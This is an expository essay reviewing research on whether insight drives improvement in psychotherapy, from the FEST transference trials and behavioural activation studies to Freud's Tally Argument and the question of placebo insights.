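Later researchers have had trouble repeating the first part of this finding. In *Sudden gains in cognitive behavioral treatment for depression* (2005), the gains were not associated with changes in thinking. But Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression* that several of the later studies did not really test the original claim. In one, researchers measured patients' thinking only before treatment began. In another, they measured thinking and symptoms at the same time, so they could not tell which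 changed first.

Lemmens and colleagues tried to test this properly with video recordings, but only eight patients had usable ones of both the session before the sudden gain and a comparison session. Changes were more frequent and stronger in the session before the gain than in the comparison session, but the differences were not statistically significant. The biggest difference was in behaviour, such as planning more enjoyable activities, rather than in thinking. The researchers also point out that sudden gains occur in therapies that do not use cognitive techniques, so changes in thinking produced by those techniques can't explain every sudden gain.

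The largest of these tests supports Tang and DeRubeis. *Cognitive Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy* analysed two groups of patients in treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, 482 people in all, and compared the 163 who had a sudden gain with similar patients who did not. In the session before the gain, the negative appraisals of those 163, such as unduly harsh conclusions about themselves, had already decreased relative to the similar patients, and they decreased further during the gain itself. This is good evidence that a change in thinking can come before relief. But patients can drop a harsh conclusion about themselves without learning where it came from or seeing a pattern in their lives, so the result supports the theory behind cognitive therapy more directly than the psychodynamic claim about insight.

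## What happens when therapists add or remove insight work?

On average, patients do about as well either way. Norwegian researchers added discussion of the patient's relationship with the therapist to a year of dynamic therapy and found no overall benefit, although patients with a history of poor relationships seemed to do better with it. In trials for depression and for fear of public speaking, treatments that spent little or no time on insight did as well as or better than those that worked on it. These trials have an advantage over the studies of timing because they assigned insight work at random, so who received it didn't depend on patients' motivation or circumstances. But they test the effect of what therapists do, which is only indirect evidence about the effect of what patients understand.

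### An experiment with one technique

The Norwegian trial is the First Experimental Study of Transference Interpretations, or FEST. *Transference* is the psychoanalytic term for the feelings and expectations that patients carry over from other relationships into the one with their therapist. Since Freud described it in 1905, therapists have disagreed about how much to discuss it with patients. Supporters think patients find a pattern more convincing when it happens in the session, where they can compare what they expect of the therapist with what the therapist does. Critics worry that discussing it makes patients too anxious, at least in short therapies, and that only people who already relate well to others can make use of it.

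In *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy* (2006), Per Høglend and colleagues in Oslo randomly assigned 100 outpatients to a year of weekly dynamic therapy, 52 with transference work and 48 without it. The patients had depression, anxiety, personality disorders or trouble with other people, and their main problem had lasted about nine years on average. The same seven experienced therapists treated both groups, after training for up to four years to be equally good at both versions.

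The researchers illustrate the difference with a patient who gets a headache because a colleague isn't doing her share of the work. In the comparison group, the therapist might say that the patient feels exploited, finds it hard to tell the colleague, and gets a headache as the feeling builds up. In the transference group, the therapist might ask whether the patient also feels that the therapist isn't doing enough and finds that hard to say.

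Not all transference work is this elaborate. *Manual for transference work scale* (Ulberg, Amlo and Høglend, 2014) divides it into five kinds. The simpler kinds include pointing out something happening between patient and therapist, or asking what the patient thinks the therapist feels. The more elaborate kinds link the relationship with the therapist to a pattern in the patient's life. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (Høglend, 2014), a review, gives an example from a 29th session. A patient who found it hard to say no to people had cut short a phone call from her mother that morning and felt terrible about it. She assumed the therapist thought she was selfish. The therapist pointed out that she had also just got the therapist to move their next appointment, and suggested she might be becoming less afraid of how people would react.

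Raters who didn't know which group a patient was in listened to 447 recorded sessions. On a scale from 0 to 20, therapists scored 8.1 for transference work in the transference group and 0.9 in the comparison group, so they had largely kept to the plan. But they scored 12.0 in the transference group and 13.5 in the comparison group for analysing the patient's *other* relationships. Because both groups received a lot of insight work, FEST shows what one way of producing insight adds to another, but not what happens when therapists stop trying to produce it.

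### Who benefited

Both groups improved considerably, with no significant difference between them at the end of therapy or one and three years later. The trial had a good chance of detecting an average difference of about half a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one.

The researchers had also chosen two characteristics in advance that might affect who benefited. These were having a personality disorder and the quality of the patient's relationships over a lifetime, including whether the patient had ever had a stable and mutual one. Among the 44 patients with poor relationships, those who had transference work scored 3.2 points higher at the end of therapy on a 100-point scale of functioning, or about half a standard deviation. Among the 55 with better relationships, there was no significant difference. The researchers had expected the opposite, as most clinicians would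 have, because they thought transference work would suit patients with good relationships.

This is the trial's best-known result, but it is less certain than it sounds. For these analyses, the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. The 3.2-point difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08), and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 6.8. The difference was 3.0 points a year after therapy and 2.2 after three years, when it was no longer significant even at the 10% level. Patients' own ratings of their problems with other people provided no evidence that transference work especially helped those with poor relationships.

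On the other hand, the comparison patients with poor relationships had more help after the trial, which may have let some of them catch up. Eleven of the 19 saw a mental health professional during the follow-up, compared with seven of the 25 who had received transference work. The researchers also interviewed every patient three years after therapy, which is rare.

Later analyses of the same patients produced larger differences in smaller groups. Høglend's review reports that 17 of 23 patients with personality disorders no longer had one after transference work, compared with 10 of 23 without it. In the original analysis, though, having a personality disorder made no detectable difference to whether transference work helped. According to *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* (2018), 55% of the 11 women with poor relationships who had transference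 work recovered, compared with none of the 11 who did not have it. But the researchers had not planned to test whether sex made a difference, and dividing 100 patients in more ways makes it more likely that some groups will differ by chance.

Transference work may even have been unhelpful for some patients. Hersoug, Ulberg and Høglend report a negative effect among those who had good relationships and also worked well with their therapist. Høglend suggests that when therapy is going well, stopping to discuss the relationship between patient and therapist can feel awkward or self-indulgent. In an earlier experiment with 43 patients, his group found that about one transference intervention per session led to better results than about six. The FEST therapists aimed for one to three.

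The psychiatrist Glen Gabbard raised several objections in an editorial, *When Is Transference Work Useful in Dynamic Psychotherapy?* (2006). The therapists may have believed that treatment without transference work was second-best, and put less effort into it. The raters could also have guessed from the recordings which group a patient was in. Both problems would tend to make transference work look more effective, so they can't easily explain why it brought no benefit on average. They are a bigger concern for the findings on patients with poor relationships, if therapists felt most handicapped treating these patients without their usual method.

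### Did insight produce the benefit?

In 2010, Johansson, Høglend and colleagues used the FEST data to test whether insight mediated the effect of transference work. Clinicians had interviewed the patients before therapy, at the end, and one and three years later, and rated how well patients understood their inner conflicts, their recurring patterns, and the links between these and past experience. In *Tolkning av overføringer gir innsikt og langtidseffekt* (2011), a report for Norwegian psychologists, Hersoug writes that insight increased twice as much over the year of therapy with transference work as without it. Among patients with poor relationships, the gain in insight statistically accounted for the long-term benefit of transference work to their relationships with family, friends and partners.

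It is odd that patients overall did no better with transference work if it doubled their gain in insight. Perhaps those with good relationships already understood enough, or had other ways of improving. The evidence that insight mediated the effect of transference work applies only to patients with poor relationships, who made up fewer than half of those in the trial.

The case studies in *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* illustrate the analysis with two women in their late thirties, both with poor relationships, who had transference work with the same male therapist. "Anne" had distant parents who valued achievement, and had never learned to ask for anything. "Jayne" had a violent, drug-addicted father, came to therapy after a panic attack, and didn't want to spend long in treatment. Both started with an insight score of 62 out of 100. Anne's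 rose to 72 by the end of therapy and 80 three years later, and she recovered. Jayne's fell to 50 and then rose to 65. She improved somewhat but did not recover.

The measure of overall functioning averages six ratings, including insight. If the six count equally, we can remove insight and see how the other five changed. During therapy, Anne's insight rose by ten points, while her average for the other five rose by only about two. That average rose by another ten in the three years after therapy. Psychodynamic theory predicts this order, with insight improving first. But Jayne's average for the other five also rose by more than eight points after therapy, even though she ended with almost the same insight as at the start. The two women also differed in their motivation, their childhoods and how openly they talked to the therapist, who reacted more negatively to Jayne and tried to control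 their conversations more.

### From understanding a feeling to bearing it

Høglend and Hagtvet (2019) reanalysed the FEST data to examine how insight might lead to better relationships. They added a second possible mediator, *tolerance for affects*, which is roughly the ability to feel, recognise and express an emotion such as anger or grief without being overwhelmed or shutting it out. For patients with poor relationships, the best-fitting model was one in which transference work helped through both insight and tolerance for affects. Much of the effect of insight was indirect. Patients who gained insight became better able to tolerate their feelings, which in turn improved their relationships.

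The extra step might matter for the man who leaves his girlfriends. He already knows that he leaves to avoid being left, but he may not be able to sit through the dread he feels when his girlfriend suggests living together. If Høglend and Hagtvet are right, his explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the dread easier to bear, perhaps because he can recognise it as an old fear and tell her about it. A patient who gained only the explanation would then change less.

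The model fitted both clinicians' ratings of relationships and patients' own reports of their problems with other people. The patients' reports are a useful check because the same clinicians rated insight and relationships from the same interviews. The fit to these reports is a little surprising, though, because in the earlier analysis they had shown no special benefit for patients with poor relationships. An indirect effect can appear without a clear overall effect, but it is then harder to say what the mediator explains.

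The order of the steps is also uncertain. Høglend and Hagtvet measured changes in insight and in tolerance for affects over the same year, so the data could not show which came first. They ruled out several alternatives to their model "with some confidence", based on which model fit best. Patients who learn to tolerate their anger may equally become more willing to look at what causes it.

### What chance decided

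FEST randomly assigned patients to therapy with or without transference work, so it is a fair test of whether that work improves outcomes and whether it increases insight. The link between insight and better relationships, *b* in the mediation formula, is still only a correlation.

Høglend acknowledges in *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* that the true cause may be an unknown variable that accompanies insight. The alliance between patient and therapist is an obvious candidate. Gabbard suggested that patients with poor relationships have difficulty seeing a therapist as someone who will help them, and that discussing this openly may strengthen the alliance. In a later analysis of FEST, transference work helped most when patients had poor relationships and a weak alliance. If the discussions built trust, and patients carried some of it into other relationships,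 trust could explain the improvement.

Høglend's group linked one specific technique, transference work, to gains in insight and then to later improvement. In his review, Høglend found no other trial that had done this. However, transference work is poorly suited to separating the effect of insight from that of the relationship with the therapist.

### A trial with teenagers

Only one sizeable trial has used the same design since, and its results were different. *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 70 Norwegians aged 16 to 18 with major depression to psychoanalytic therapy with or without transference work. One withdrew, which left 39 in the group with transference work and 30 in the group without it. The therapists offered 28 weekly sessions, and the patients attended about 18 on average. The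 table shows average scores for functioning, where higher is better, and for depression, where higher is worse.

| | Start | End of therapy | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning, with transference work | 61.1 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Functioning, without | 61.2 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Depression (patients' ratings), with | 28.2 | 15.5 | 8.4 |
| Depression (patients' ratings), without | 29.1 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
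| Depression (clinicians' ratings), with | 21.7 | 12.8 | 7.1 |
| Depression (clinicians' ratings), without | 24.1 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

Functioning, the primary outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. Depression fell about equally in both during therapy. Afterwards, the teenagers who had received transference work kept improving, while the others improved less or stayed the same. From week 12 to the one-year follow-up, depression fell significantly faster with transference work on both measures.

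Ulberg and colleagues did not test whether insight caused the benefit that appeared after therapy ended, though such a delay would make sense if patients take time to put an insight into practice. They suggest instead that teenagers who are invited to criticise their therapist may turn less anger on themselves, and that talking about a relationship while it is going on gives them practice at something depressed teenagers tend to avoid.

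There are also reasons to doubt that the difference is real. The researchers chose week 12 as the dividing point after looking at how the scores had moved, which makes it easier to find a difference. They had wanted 100 patients but had 69, and only 64% of those came to the one-year assessment. The therapists' preferences may also have affected the results. *Therapists’ Experiences of Psychodynamic Therapy with and without Transference Interventions*, based on interviews with six of them, reports that leaving out transference work could feel like a limitation. The trial also does not really replicate FEST, where the apparent benefit was in functioning and only for some patients.

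### Treatments that do without insight

In both Norwegian trials, every therapist tried to help patients understand themselves. Other researchers have compared insight work with something quite different. The classic example is Gordon Paul's *Insight vs. desensitization in psychotherapy* (1966), an experiment with 96 American students in a public speaking course who were afraid of giving speeches.

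Five experienced therapists, who mostly did insight-oriented work in their own practices, each treated students in three ways. Fifteen students had insight-oriented therapy, in which they talked about themselves and where their anxiety came from. Another 15 had *systematic desensitisation*, in which they learned to relax their muscles deeply and then stayed relaxed while imagining more and more frightening situations, ending with a speech to an audience. A third group of 15 got attention from the therapist and a dummy pill they believed was a tranquilliser. The remaining students had no treatment.

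Before and after treatment, observers watched the students give a speech and counted visible signs of anxiety, such as trembling hands. All 15 students who had desensitisation became clearly less anxious by this measure, compared with nine of the 15 who had insight therapy, 11 of the 15 who took the dummy pill and about a quarter of the untreated students. When Paul followed up two years later, 85% of the desensitisation group were significantly improved, against 50% of both the insight and dummy pill groups and 22% of the untreated students. Desensitisation was clearly better than both insight therapy and the dummy pill. There was no sign that insight therapy was better than the pill, and the difference of two students after treatment is too small to show that it was worse.

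In *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression*, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 adults with major depression to up to 20 sessions of one of three treatments. The first was *behavioural activation*, the part of cognitive therapy in which the therapist helps patients plan and do more of the activities that depression has made them give up. The second added techniques for noticing and questioning automatic negative thoughts. The third was full cognitive therapy, which also deals with the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts, such as "nobody could love me". In cognitive therapy's terms, patients had to understand more in each treatment than in the one before.

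The full therapy was no better than either of the shorter versions at the end of treatment or six months later. The four therapists were experienced in cognitive therapy and expected the full version to work best, so their bias is unlikely to explain this result. The sample size might explain it, because a trial with about 50 patients in each group will often fail to detect a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

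The COBRA trial in England dealt with that problem. Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 440 adults with depression to behavioural activation (221) or cognitive-behavioural therapy (219), again for up to 20 sessions, with the option of four more later. A year after joining the trial, patients in both groups scored 8.4 on average on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.5. This ruled out a disadvantage of 1.9 points for behavioural activation, the threshold the researchers had set before the trial for judging it no worse. Behavioural activation was cheaper because junior mental health workers with no professional training in psychotherapy gave it, while qualified psychotherapists gave the cognitive-behavioural therapy.

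COBRA is the strongest of these trials, and it is good evidence that the average depressed patient does not need to examine their thoughts with a therapist to get better. It is weaker evidence about insight in the psychodynamic sense, since neither treatment focused mainly on where patients' patterns came from. It also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many patients would have recovered anyway. That number can be large. In *Short-term analytically oriented psychotherapy versus behavior therapy*, a 1975 trial with 94 outpatients, behaviour therapy and analytic therapy relieved patients' main symptoms equally well over four months, and patients in both groups did better than those on a waiting list. A year after the trial began, the waiting-list patients had caught up.

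Trials for borderline personality disorder test something closer to the psychodynamic idea of insight. Høglend's review describes one in which 90 patients had transference-focused therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy (which teaches skills for managing emotions) or supportive therapy. The patients in transference-focused therapy improved more in *reflective function*, the ability to make sense of their own and other people's feelings and motives. But after a year they had not improved more on the main outcomes, which casts some doubt on the view that insight causes change. In another trial, with 104 patients, however, transference-focused therapy reduced borderline symptoms more than treatment by experienced therapists in the community did.

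### Were the insight therapies too short?

Psychodynamic therapists can fairly object that Paul's experiment favoured desensitisation. His students had five sessions in six weeks. Desensitisation can be completed in five sessions, but few therapists would expect anyone to uncover and work through a lifelong pattern in that time. The students also had one specific fear, public speaking. Behavioural methods work best on specific fears, and students don't need to know why audiences frighten them to get through a speech.

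The complaint has less force against the 1975 trial, whose patients had anxiety or personality disorders and were in treatment for four months. *A One-Year Follow-up of Two Forms of Brief Psychotherapy* found no difference in how patients rated their own improvement a year after brief behavioural or analytic treatment, so there was no sign in these ratings that the benefits of insight come later. But both treatments were short, and a longer analytic therapy might have produced more improvement than the behavioural one.

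Length does not explain the average result in FEST, where patients had about 33 sessions and the researchers followed them for three more years. Defenders of insight would have to argue instead that the comparison group was also getting insight work. To settle this, researchers would have to compare a long insight therapy with an equally long and equally credible therapy that avoids insight altogether. It would be hard to deliver a year of weekly sessions in which the therapist never comments on a pattern, and patients would probably notice the patterns themselves.

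### Insight without insight work

Patients in behavioural treatments may gain insight too, which is a more serious problem for anyone using these trials to argue against insight. In behavioural activation, patients typically record what they do and how they feel, and talk with the therapist about what they are avoiding. A man who sees from his record that he cancels on his friends whenever he feels low, and feels worse every time, has gained insight into a recurring pattern and how it relates to his symptoms, even though nobody has told him where the pattern came from.

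Jacobson and colleagues found some support for this. Behavioural activation changed patients' negative thinking, including their habit of blaming themselves when things went wrong, as much as full cognitive therapy did, although the therapists had not worked on their thoughts. The trial shows, much as Hobbs would have predicted, that patients' thinking can change without their talking about their thoughts, but it can't show that these changes are unimportant.

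The strength of this reply depends on what counts as insight. If insight includes any new and useful thought about oneself, almost every successful treatment will produce some, and no trial could count against the reply. If insight means understanding one's patterns in relationships, the reply is weaker, because the cognitive therapy patients whom Jennissen and colleagues studied improved without gaining much of that understanding. Nobody measured this kind of insight in Paul's students or in the COBRA patients, so those trials can show that insight work was unnecessary for the average patient, but not whether the patients who recovered came to understand themselves during treatment.

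## Does an insight have to be true to help?

An insight probably doesn't have to be true in every detail to help. Patients recover in therapies that explain the same problem in very different ways, and those explanations are unlikely to all be true. But accuracy may still help. In a study of 43 patients, those whose therapists gave more accurate interpretations tended to improve more. The evidence is mostly indirect because researchers can't ethically deliberately give patients false explanations.

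### Freud's argument from cures

Early critics of psychoanalysis suspected that patients accepted their analysts' interpretations, and perhaps even recovered, because of suggestion. In a 1917 lecture, Freud replied that an analyst could easily talk a patient into a theory, but that this would not touch the illness. Patients would overcome their conflicts only if the ideas they were given "tally with what is real" in them. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). In simplified form, his reconstruction has three premises:

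1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
2. Without this correct insight, no patient is lastingly cured.
3. Psychoanalysis has lastingly cured some patients.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, the cured patients must have had correct insight. If premise 1 is also true, they got that insight from the analysis rather than on their own, so their analysts' interpretations must have been correct. Every lasting cure would then be evidence for the interpretations and for the theory of neurosis they were based on.

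But premises 1 and 2 together imply that nobody gets over a neurosis for good without psychoanalysis. A single person who recovers without treatment would refute one of them, and by 1926 Freud himself accepted that such recoveries sometimes happen. The success of rival therapies is also evidence against the premises. In Gordon Paul's experiment, most of the students who had desensitisation were still less afraid of public speaking two years later, though their treatment had included no interpretation.

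An analyst might answer that a fear of giving speeches is not a neurosis. That reply works only if "neurosis" is defined without mentioning how people recover from it. Otherwise premise 2 is true by definition and is not a factual claim about patients. The analyst might instead answer that Paul removed a symptom and left its cause in place. In that case the fear should return or something else should replace it, and two years is a reasonable time to wait for either.

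Giving up premise 1 would be a better defence. People who recover without analysis may have reached a correct insight alone, or with another kind of therapist. But then a cure is no longer evidence that the analyst was right, since the patient may have worked out the truth even if the analyst was wrong. Premise 2 also has problems. For example, some depressed patients improved in cognitive therapy while gaining little insight into their relationships.

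Philosophers still disagree about how much Freud relied on this argument. *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* (2022) maintains that it was less important to him than Grünbaum thought, and that it would serve modern evangelists equally well, since a convert whose life has improved could say that only the true faith could have done it. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) explains that if something other than insight can account for the cures, they support neither the claim that repressed desires cause neurosis nor the claim that insight relieves it. Both claims could still be true. *Freud's 'Tally' Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* (2022) says that therapy researchers too often neglect the difference between whether a therapy works and whether its theory explains why.

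### Placebo insights

If a patient's recovery doesn't show that an insight is true, some helpful insights may be false. In *Placebo insight*, the philosopher David Jopling (2001) argues that insight-oriented therapies are very likely to produce placebo insights. These are illusions or useful misunderstandings of oneself that convincingly resemble true insights but explain nothing.

Suppose the man who leaves his girlfriends has an older sister, who remembers him dropping every close friend when he was seven, two years before their father left. His explanation would then be wrong, or at least incomplete. It could still have helped him, for example by persuading him that he is frightened rather than cruel.

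Jopling adds that therapy can create evidence for a false insight, because it produces some of the feelings and behaviour that patients then think they have discovered. After months of discussing abandonment, the man might feel abandoned when his therapist goes on holiday. He would naturally take this as confirmation, even if he would never have felt that way before therapy.

It can be hard to tell discovery from suggestion, even with a record of what the therapist and patient said. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) includes an example based on several real cases. A patient suddenly goes quiet, and the therapist wonders aloud whether this is because the therapist has just looked at the clock. "Don't know. Maybe," says the patient. The therapist suggests that the patient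 took the glance for a lack of interest. The patient then reports having been really offended, and the therapist connects this with the patient's parents. The therapist may have helped the patient recognise a hurt or may have suggested it. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues repeat the common advice to offer interpretations as tentative hypotheses, which should at least make a wrong one easier to reject.

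Patients seem to learn what their treatment teaches. McAleavey and Castonguay describe a 1996 study by Gershefski and colleagues, who looked at what patients in a large American depression trial had found most helpful. Patients in cognitive-behavioural therapy were the most likely to mention learning about their thinking, those in interpersonal therapy about relationships, and those on the antidepressant imipramine about biology. We would expect this pattern if Jopling is right, but depression can have several causes, and each group may have learned something true about one of them.

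Exploring oneself does not reliably produce the feeling of insight. McAleavey and Castonguay studied 401 sessions with 31 clients and found that clients reported less insight after sessions in which the therapist had used more exploratory techniques than usual. This may be because therapists explore more when a client is stuck.

Jopling gives good reasons to think that patients can't recognise a true insight by how convincing it feels, but we can't tell from them how many insights are placebos. To find out, researchers would need to check patients' explanations against something outside therapy, like the sister's memories, and most explanations of a person's life can't be checked that way.

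### An explanation the patient can use

Wampold, Imel, Bhati and Johnson-Jennings (2007), in a chapter called *Insight as a Common Factor*, think that all successful therapies give patients an explanation they can accept, and that it need not be accurate. Wampold (2012), in *Humanism as a Common Factor in Psychotherapy*, also calls the scientific basis of the explanation "irrelevant" and says that what matters is that the patient accepts the explanation and that it is adaptive.

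In Wampold's account, people come to therapy with an explanation that offers no way out, such as "that's just how I am". The therapist replaces it with one that implies a solution, which gives the patient hope. The patient then has to do something healthy, such as seeing more people or expressing a feeling, and comes to believe that their own efforts can control the problem. Wampold cites research suggesting that patients who credit their relief to something external are likely to relapse. So he too thinks an explanation is not enough without action.

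One of his examples comes from a 1986 textbook chapter by Donald Meichenbaum, a founder of cognitive-behavioural therapy. The therapist told anxious clients that their fear depended largely on what they were thinking while their bodies were aroused. Meichenbaum acknowledged that researchers had criticised this theory, but said it had "an aura of plausibility that the clients tend to accept".

As evidence, Wampold cites a meta-analysis he co-wrote, which found that therapies adapted to patients' cultures worked better than unadapted ones, particularly when therapists had adapted the explanation. This supports the idea that patients need an explanation they can accept. It gives weaker support to the idea that accuracy doesn't matter, because an explanation that fits a patient's culture may also describe that patient's life more accurately.

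If an explanation counts as "adaptive" whenever the patient gets better, the theory can never be wrong. Suppose the man decides that he keeps choosing the wrong women. He can easily accept this, it gives him hope, and he can act on it by looking for a different kind of woman. He would presumably leave her too. Wampold could reply that this explanation is not adaptive, but it fails because it is wrong about what happens when his relationships become serious. An explanation may therefore need to be true about the present pattern, even if it can be false about where the pattern came from.

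### Do accurate interpretations work better?

Paul Crits-Christoph, Andrew Cooper and Lester Luborsky tested this in *The Accuracy of Therapists' Interpretations and the Outcome of Dynamic Psychotherapy* (1988). They studied 43 patients whom 28 therapists treated for about a year on average. Clinicians read transcripts of early sessions, usually the third and fifth, and identified each patient's main relationship pattern from about ten stories the patient had told about other people. The pattern consisted of what the patient wanted from others, how others responded, and how the patient reacted. One patient, for instance, wanted to be close to people, was rejected and felt lonely. Other clinicians, who did not know how the therapy had turned out, then rated from 1 to 4 how well each of the therapist's interpretations matched each part of the pattern.

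Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found that patients improved more when their therapists were more accurate about what the patients wanted and how others responded. This accuracy correlated at 0.44 with improvement, adjusted for the patient's starting point, and at 0.38 with patients' and therapists' ratings of benefit. Accuracy about the patient's own reactions was only weakly correlated with these outcomes (0.07 and 0.16). Adjusting for the alliance and for therapists' general errors barely changed the first two correlations. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.44 correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.65. Accuracy about patients' wishes and others' responses was also low, averaging 1.65, so the study mostly compared low accuracy with slightly higher accuracy.

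The interpretations came so early that they were probably not accurate only because patients had already improved and could describe their patterns more clearly. But patients with simple patterns or mild problems may be easier both to understand and to treat. Earlier reviews that Zilcha-Mano and colleagues summarise also found that accuracy predicted outcome but could not show that it caused the improvement.

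"Accurate" here means that the therapist's remarks agreed with other clinicians' reading of the patient's stories. Nobody checked whether the stories were true. If the man told ten stories in which a woman was about to leave him, the interpretation "you expect to be left" would score well even if none of the women had thought of leaving. It would be right about his expectations, and that may be enough to help him. The study therefore supports the value of accuracy about a patient's present pattern, but it doesn't support Freud's argument, which was meant to establish the hidden causes of the illness.

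Wampold's view could also explain the correlation, since patients may more easily accept an interpretation that fits the stories they have just told. But his view doesn't easily explain why accuracy about patients' own reactions made so little difference. People generally know when they are lonely or angry, so they should readily accept a therapist's remark that they are. Perhaps patients accept such remarks easily but learn nothing new from them, and so have no reason to act differently.

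Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found 18 samples, with 1,011 patients in total, in which researchers had related interpretations to some result of therapy. Only two of the studies assessed whether the interpretations were accurate. The one not yet discussed, by Silberschatz and colleagues (1986), followed three patients. All three engaged more deeply with their feelings after more accurate interpretations. The correlation between accuracy and depth of engagement was 0.54 for the patient who did very well in therapy, 0.28 for the one who did moderately well and 0.25 for the one who did badly. The correlations ranked in the same order as the outcomes, which is encouraging, but with three patients that could easily be chance.

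### When patient and evaluator disagree

Front and colleagues compared patients' ratings of their own insight with clinicians' ratings in a study of 393 counselling patients. Before therapy, the patients' ratings were more closely related to their symptoms than the clinicians' were, with coefficients of −0.40 and −0.18. When the two disagreed, patients who rated their insight higher than the clinician did had milder symptoms than those who rated it lower. People who believe they understand themselves seem to feel better, even when a professional is doubtful. This is roughly what we would expect if Wampold is right, but it could also be because the patients rated their own symptoms, and people who feel wretched tend to think poorly of themselves in general. However, when patient and clinician agreed that insight was very high, symptoms were somewhat worse again, which Front and colleagues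 think may reflect painful brooding.

The results for gains in insight during therapy were different. Neither the patient's view of the gain nor the clinician's explained improvement alone, but the combination of the two did. We should expect this if real understanding matters more than confidence, because a clinician is more likely to notice a real gain. However, the ratings of change as a whole did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.085), and few patients had a second interview. Patients who by both accounts had gained hardly any insight also improved a good deal.

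The clinicians might have agreed with a patient's mistaken explanation, because they had only the patient's account to go on. They were also rating self-understanding in general, so a high score does not mean that any particular explanation was correct.

### Truth, belief and action

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an insight is true, whether the patient believes it, and whether it suggests something different to do. The answers can differ for the same insight. Suppose the man panics whenever a relationship becomes serious, and would have done so even if his father had stayed. The table shows some conclusions he might hear or reach in therapy.

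| Conclusion | Is it true? | Does he believe it? | What would he do differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I panic when things get serious" | Yes | No | Nothing |
| "I panic when things get serious" | Yes | Yes | Let the panic pass before deciding |
| "I panic when things get serious because my father left" | Only the first half | Yes | Let the panic pass before deciding |
| "I keep choosing the wrong women" | No | Yes | Look for someone else |
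| "My father ruined me for relationships" | No | Yes | Nothing |

Freud argued that an insight must be true to cure, so the third conclusion should not cure the man. Wampold's view implies that it could help as much as the second, because he believes both and they lead him to do the same thing. The success of therapies that ignore the past supports Wampold on this point. But truth can still matter, because the fourth conclusion leads the man to repeat the pattern with someone new.

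A trial could test whether an interpretation helps more when it is accurate, without asking therapists to say things they knew to be false. Half the patients would get an interpretation based on their own stories, and the other half would get one typical of people with the same diagnosis. Both groups would get the same advice about what to do, and would rate how convincing they found the interpretation. If the first group improved more, even though both groups found their interpretations equally convincing, neither belief nor advice could easily explain the difference.

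## Why do people who understand a problem often keep doing it?

People who know what to change may still be unable to change it. They may be afraid to give up an old reaction, or a familiar situation may trigger it out of habit before they have time to think. In experiments, persuading people to intend something different also changes their behaviour, but only about half as much as it changes their intentions. Getting people to say something different has sometimes changed what they did. This worked best when they talked about a specific, easy act and had some reason to do what they had said.

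### Patients who knew what to change

*No Change?* (De Smet, Meganck and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 patients who were no less depressed after therapy. They came from a trial in Ghent, Belgium, that randomly assigned adults with major depression to 16 to 20 sessions of cognitive-behavioural or psychodynamic therapy. Of the 74 patients with scores from the end of therapy, 22 had not reliably changed, meaning their score on a 63-point depression questionnaire had moved by less than 9.6 points in either direction. The study left out three of them who had quit therapy early. The remaining 12 women and seven men, aged 21 to 59, averaged 30 points both before and after therapy, roughly where moderate depression becomes severe.

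Each interview took place in the week after therapy ended and lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked what had changed, what hadn't, and what had helped or got in the way. Without starting from a hypothesis, the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes, and looked for one idea that connected the themes. They settled on "knowing versus doing", the idea that patients were stuck between the two.

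Fifteen of the 19 patients said they had gained insight, and 14 felt mentally steadier or stronger. One woman had talked a lot in therapy about how she made her own life difficult by setting herself very high standards and accepting no help. Another patient had "improved on the level of knowing" but much less in practice. Thirteen patients felt unable to change. They couldn't get started on things, or they kept repeating the same cycle.

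The patients gave several reasons for being stuck. All 19 thought therapy had reached a limit. Some of those in psychodynamic therapy had wanted advice or tools, while some in cognitive-behavioural therapy had found it too superficial. Sixteen described some resistance of their own, such as not wanting to do the exercises. Sixteen also had stressful personal lives. One man's brother-in-law shouted at him for being slow and costing the family business a fortune, which he could not have stopped by understanding himself better.

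In another study, *We Just Did Not Get on*, young adults who had not improved in psychodynamic therapy made similar complaints. They felt that therapy was "spinning one's wheels", partly because it focused too much on understanding.

These interviews show that patients can feel they have gained insight and still be as depressed as before. But De Smet and colleagues did not interview patients who had recovered, who may have gained more insight or a different kind, so the interviews do not show that insight is useless. Nobody checked whether the patients' insights were correct. A lack of initiative is also a symptom of depression, so the patients' failure to act may have been a result of their depression rather than the reason it persisted.

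In other studies, patients who do well in therapy often say in interviews that their relationships have changed. The patients in De Smet and colleagues' study reported changes in how they felt about themselves, but not in how they got on with other people.

### Working through, new experiences and habits

In his 1914 paper "Remembering, Repeating and Working-Through", Freud described analysts who complained that pointing out a patient's resistance (whatever in the patient opposed the treatment) had changed nothing. Freud answered that naming the resistance was only the beginning. The patient then needed time to get to know it, and to overcome it by continuing the analysis in spite of it, which he called *working through*. The man who leaves his girlfriends would repeatedly have to notice the urge to leave, perhaps with friends and his therapist as well as with girlfriends, until he recognised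 it early enough to resist it.

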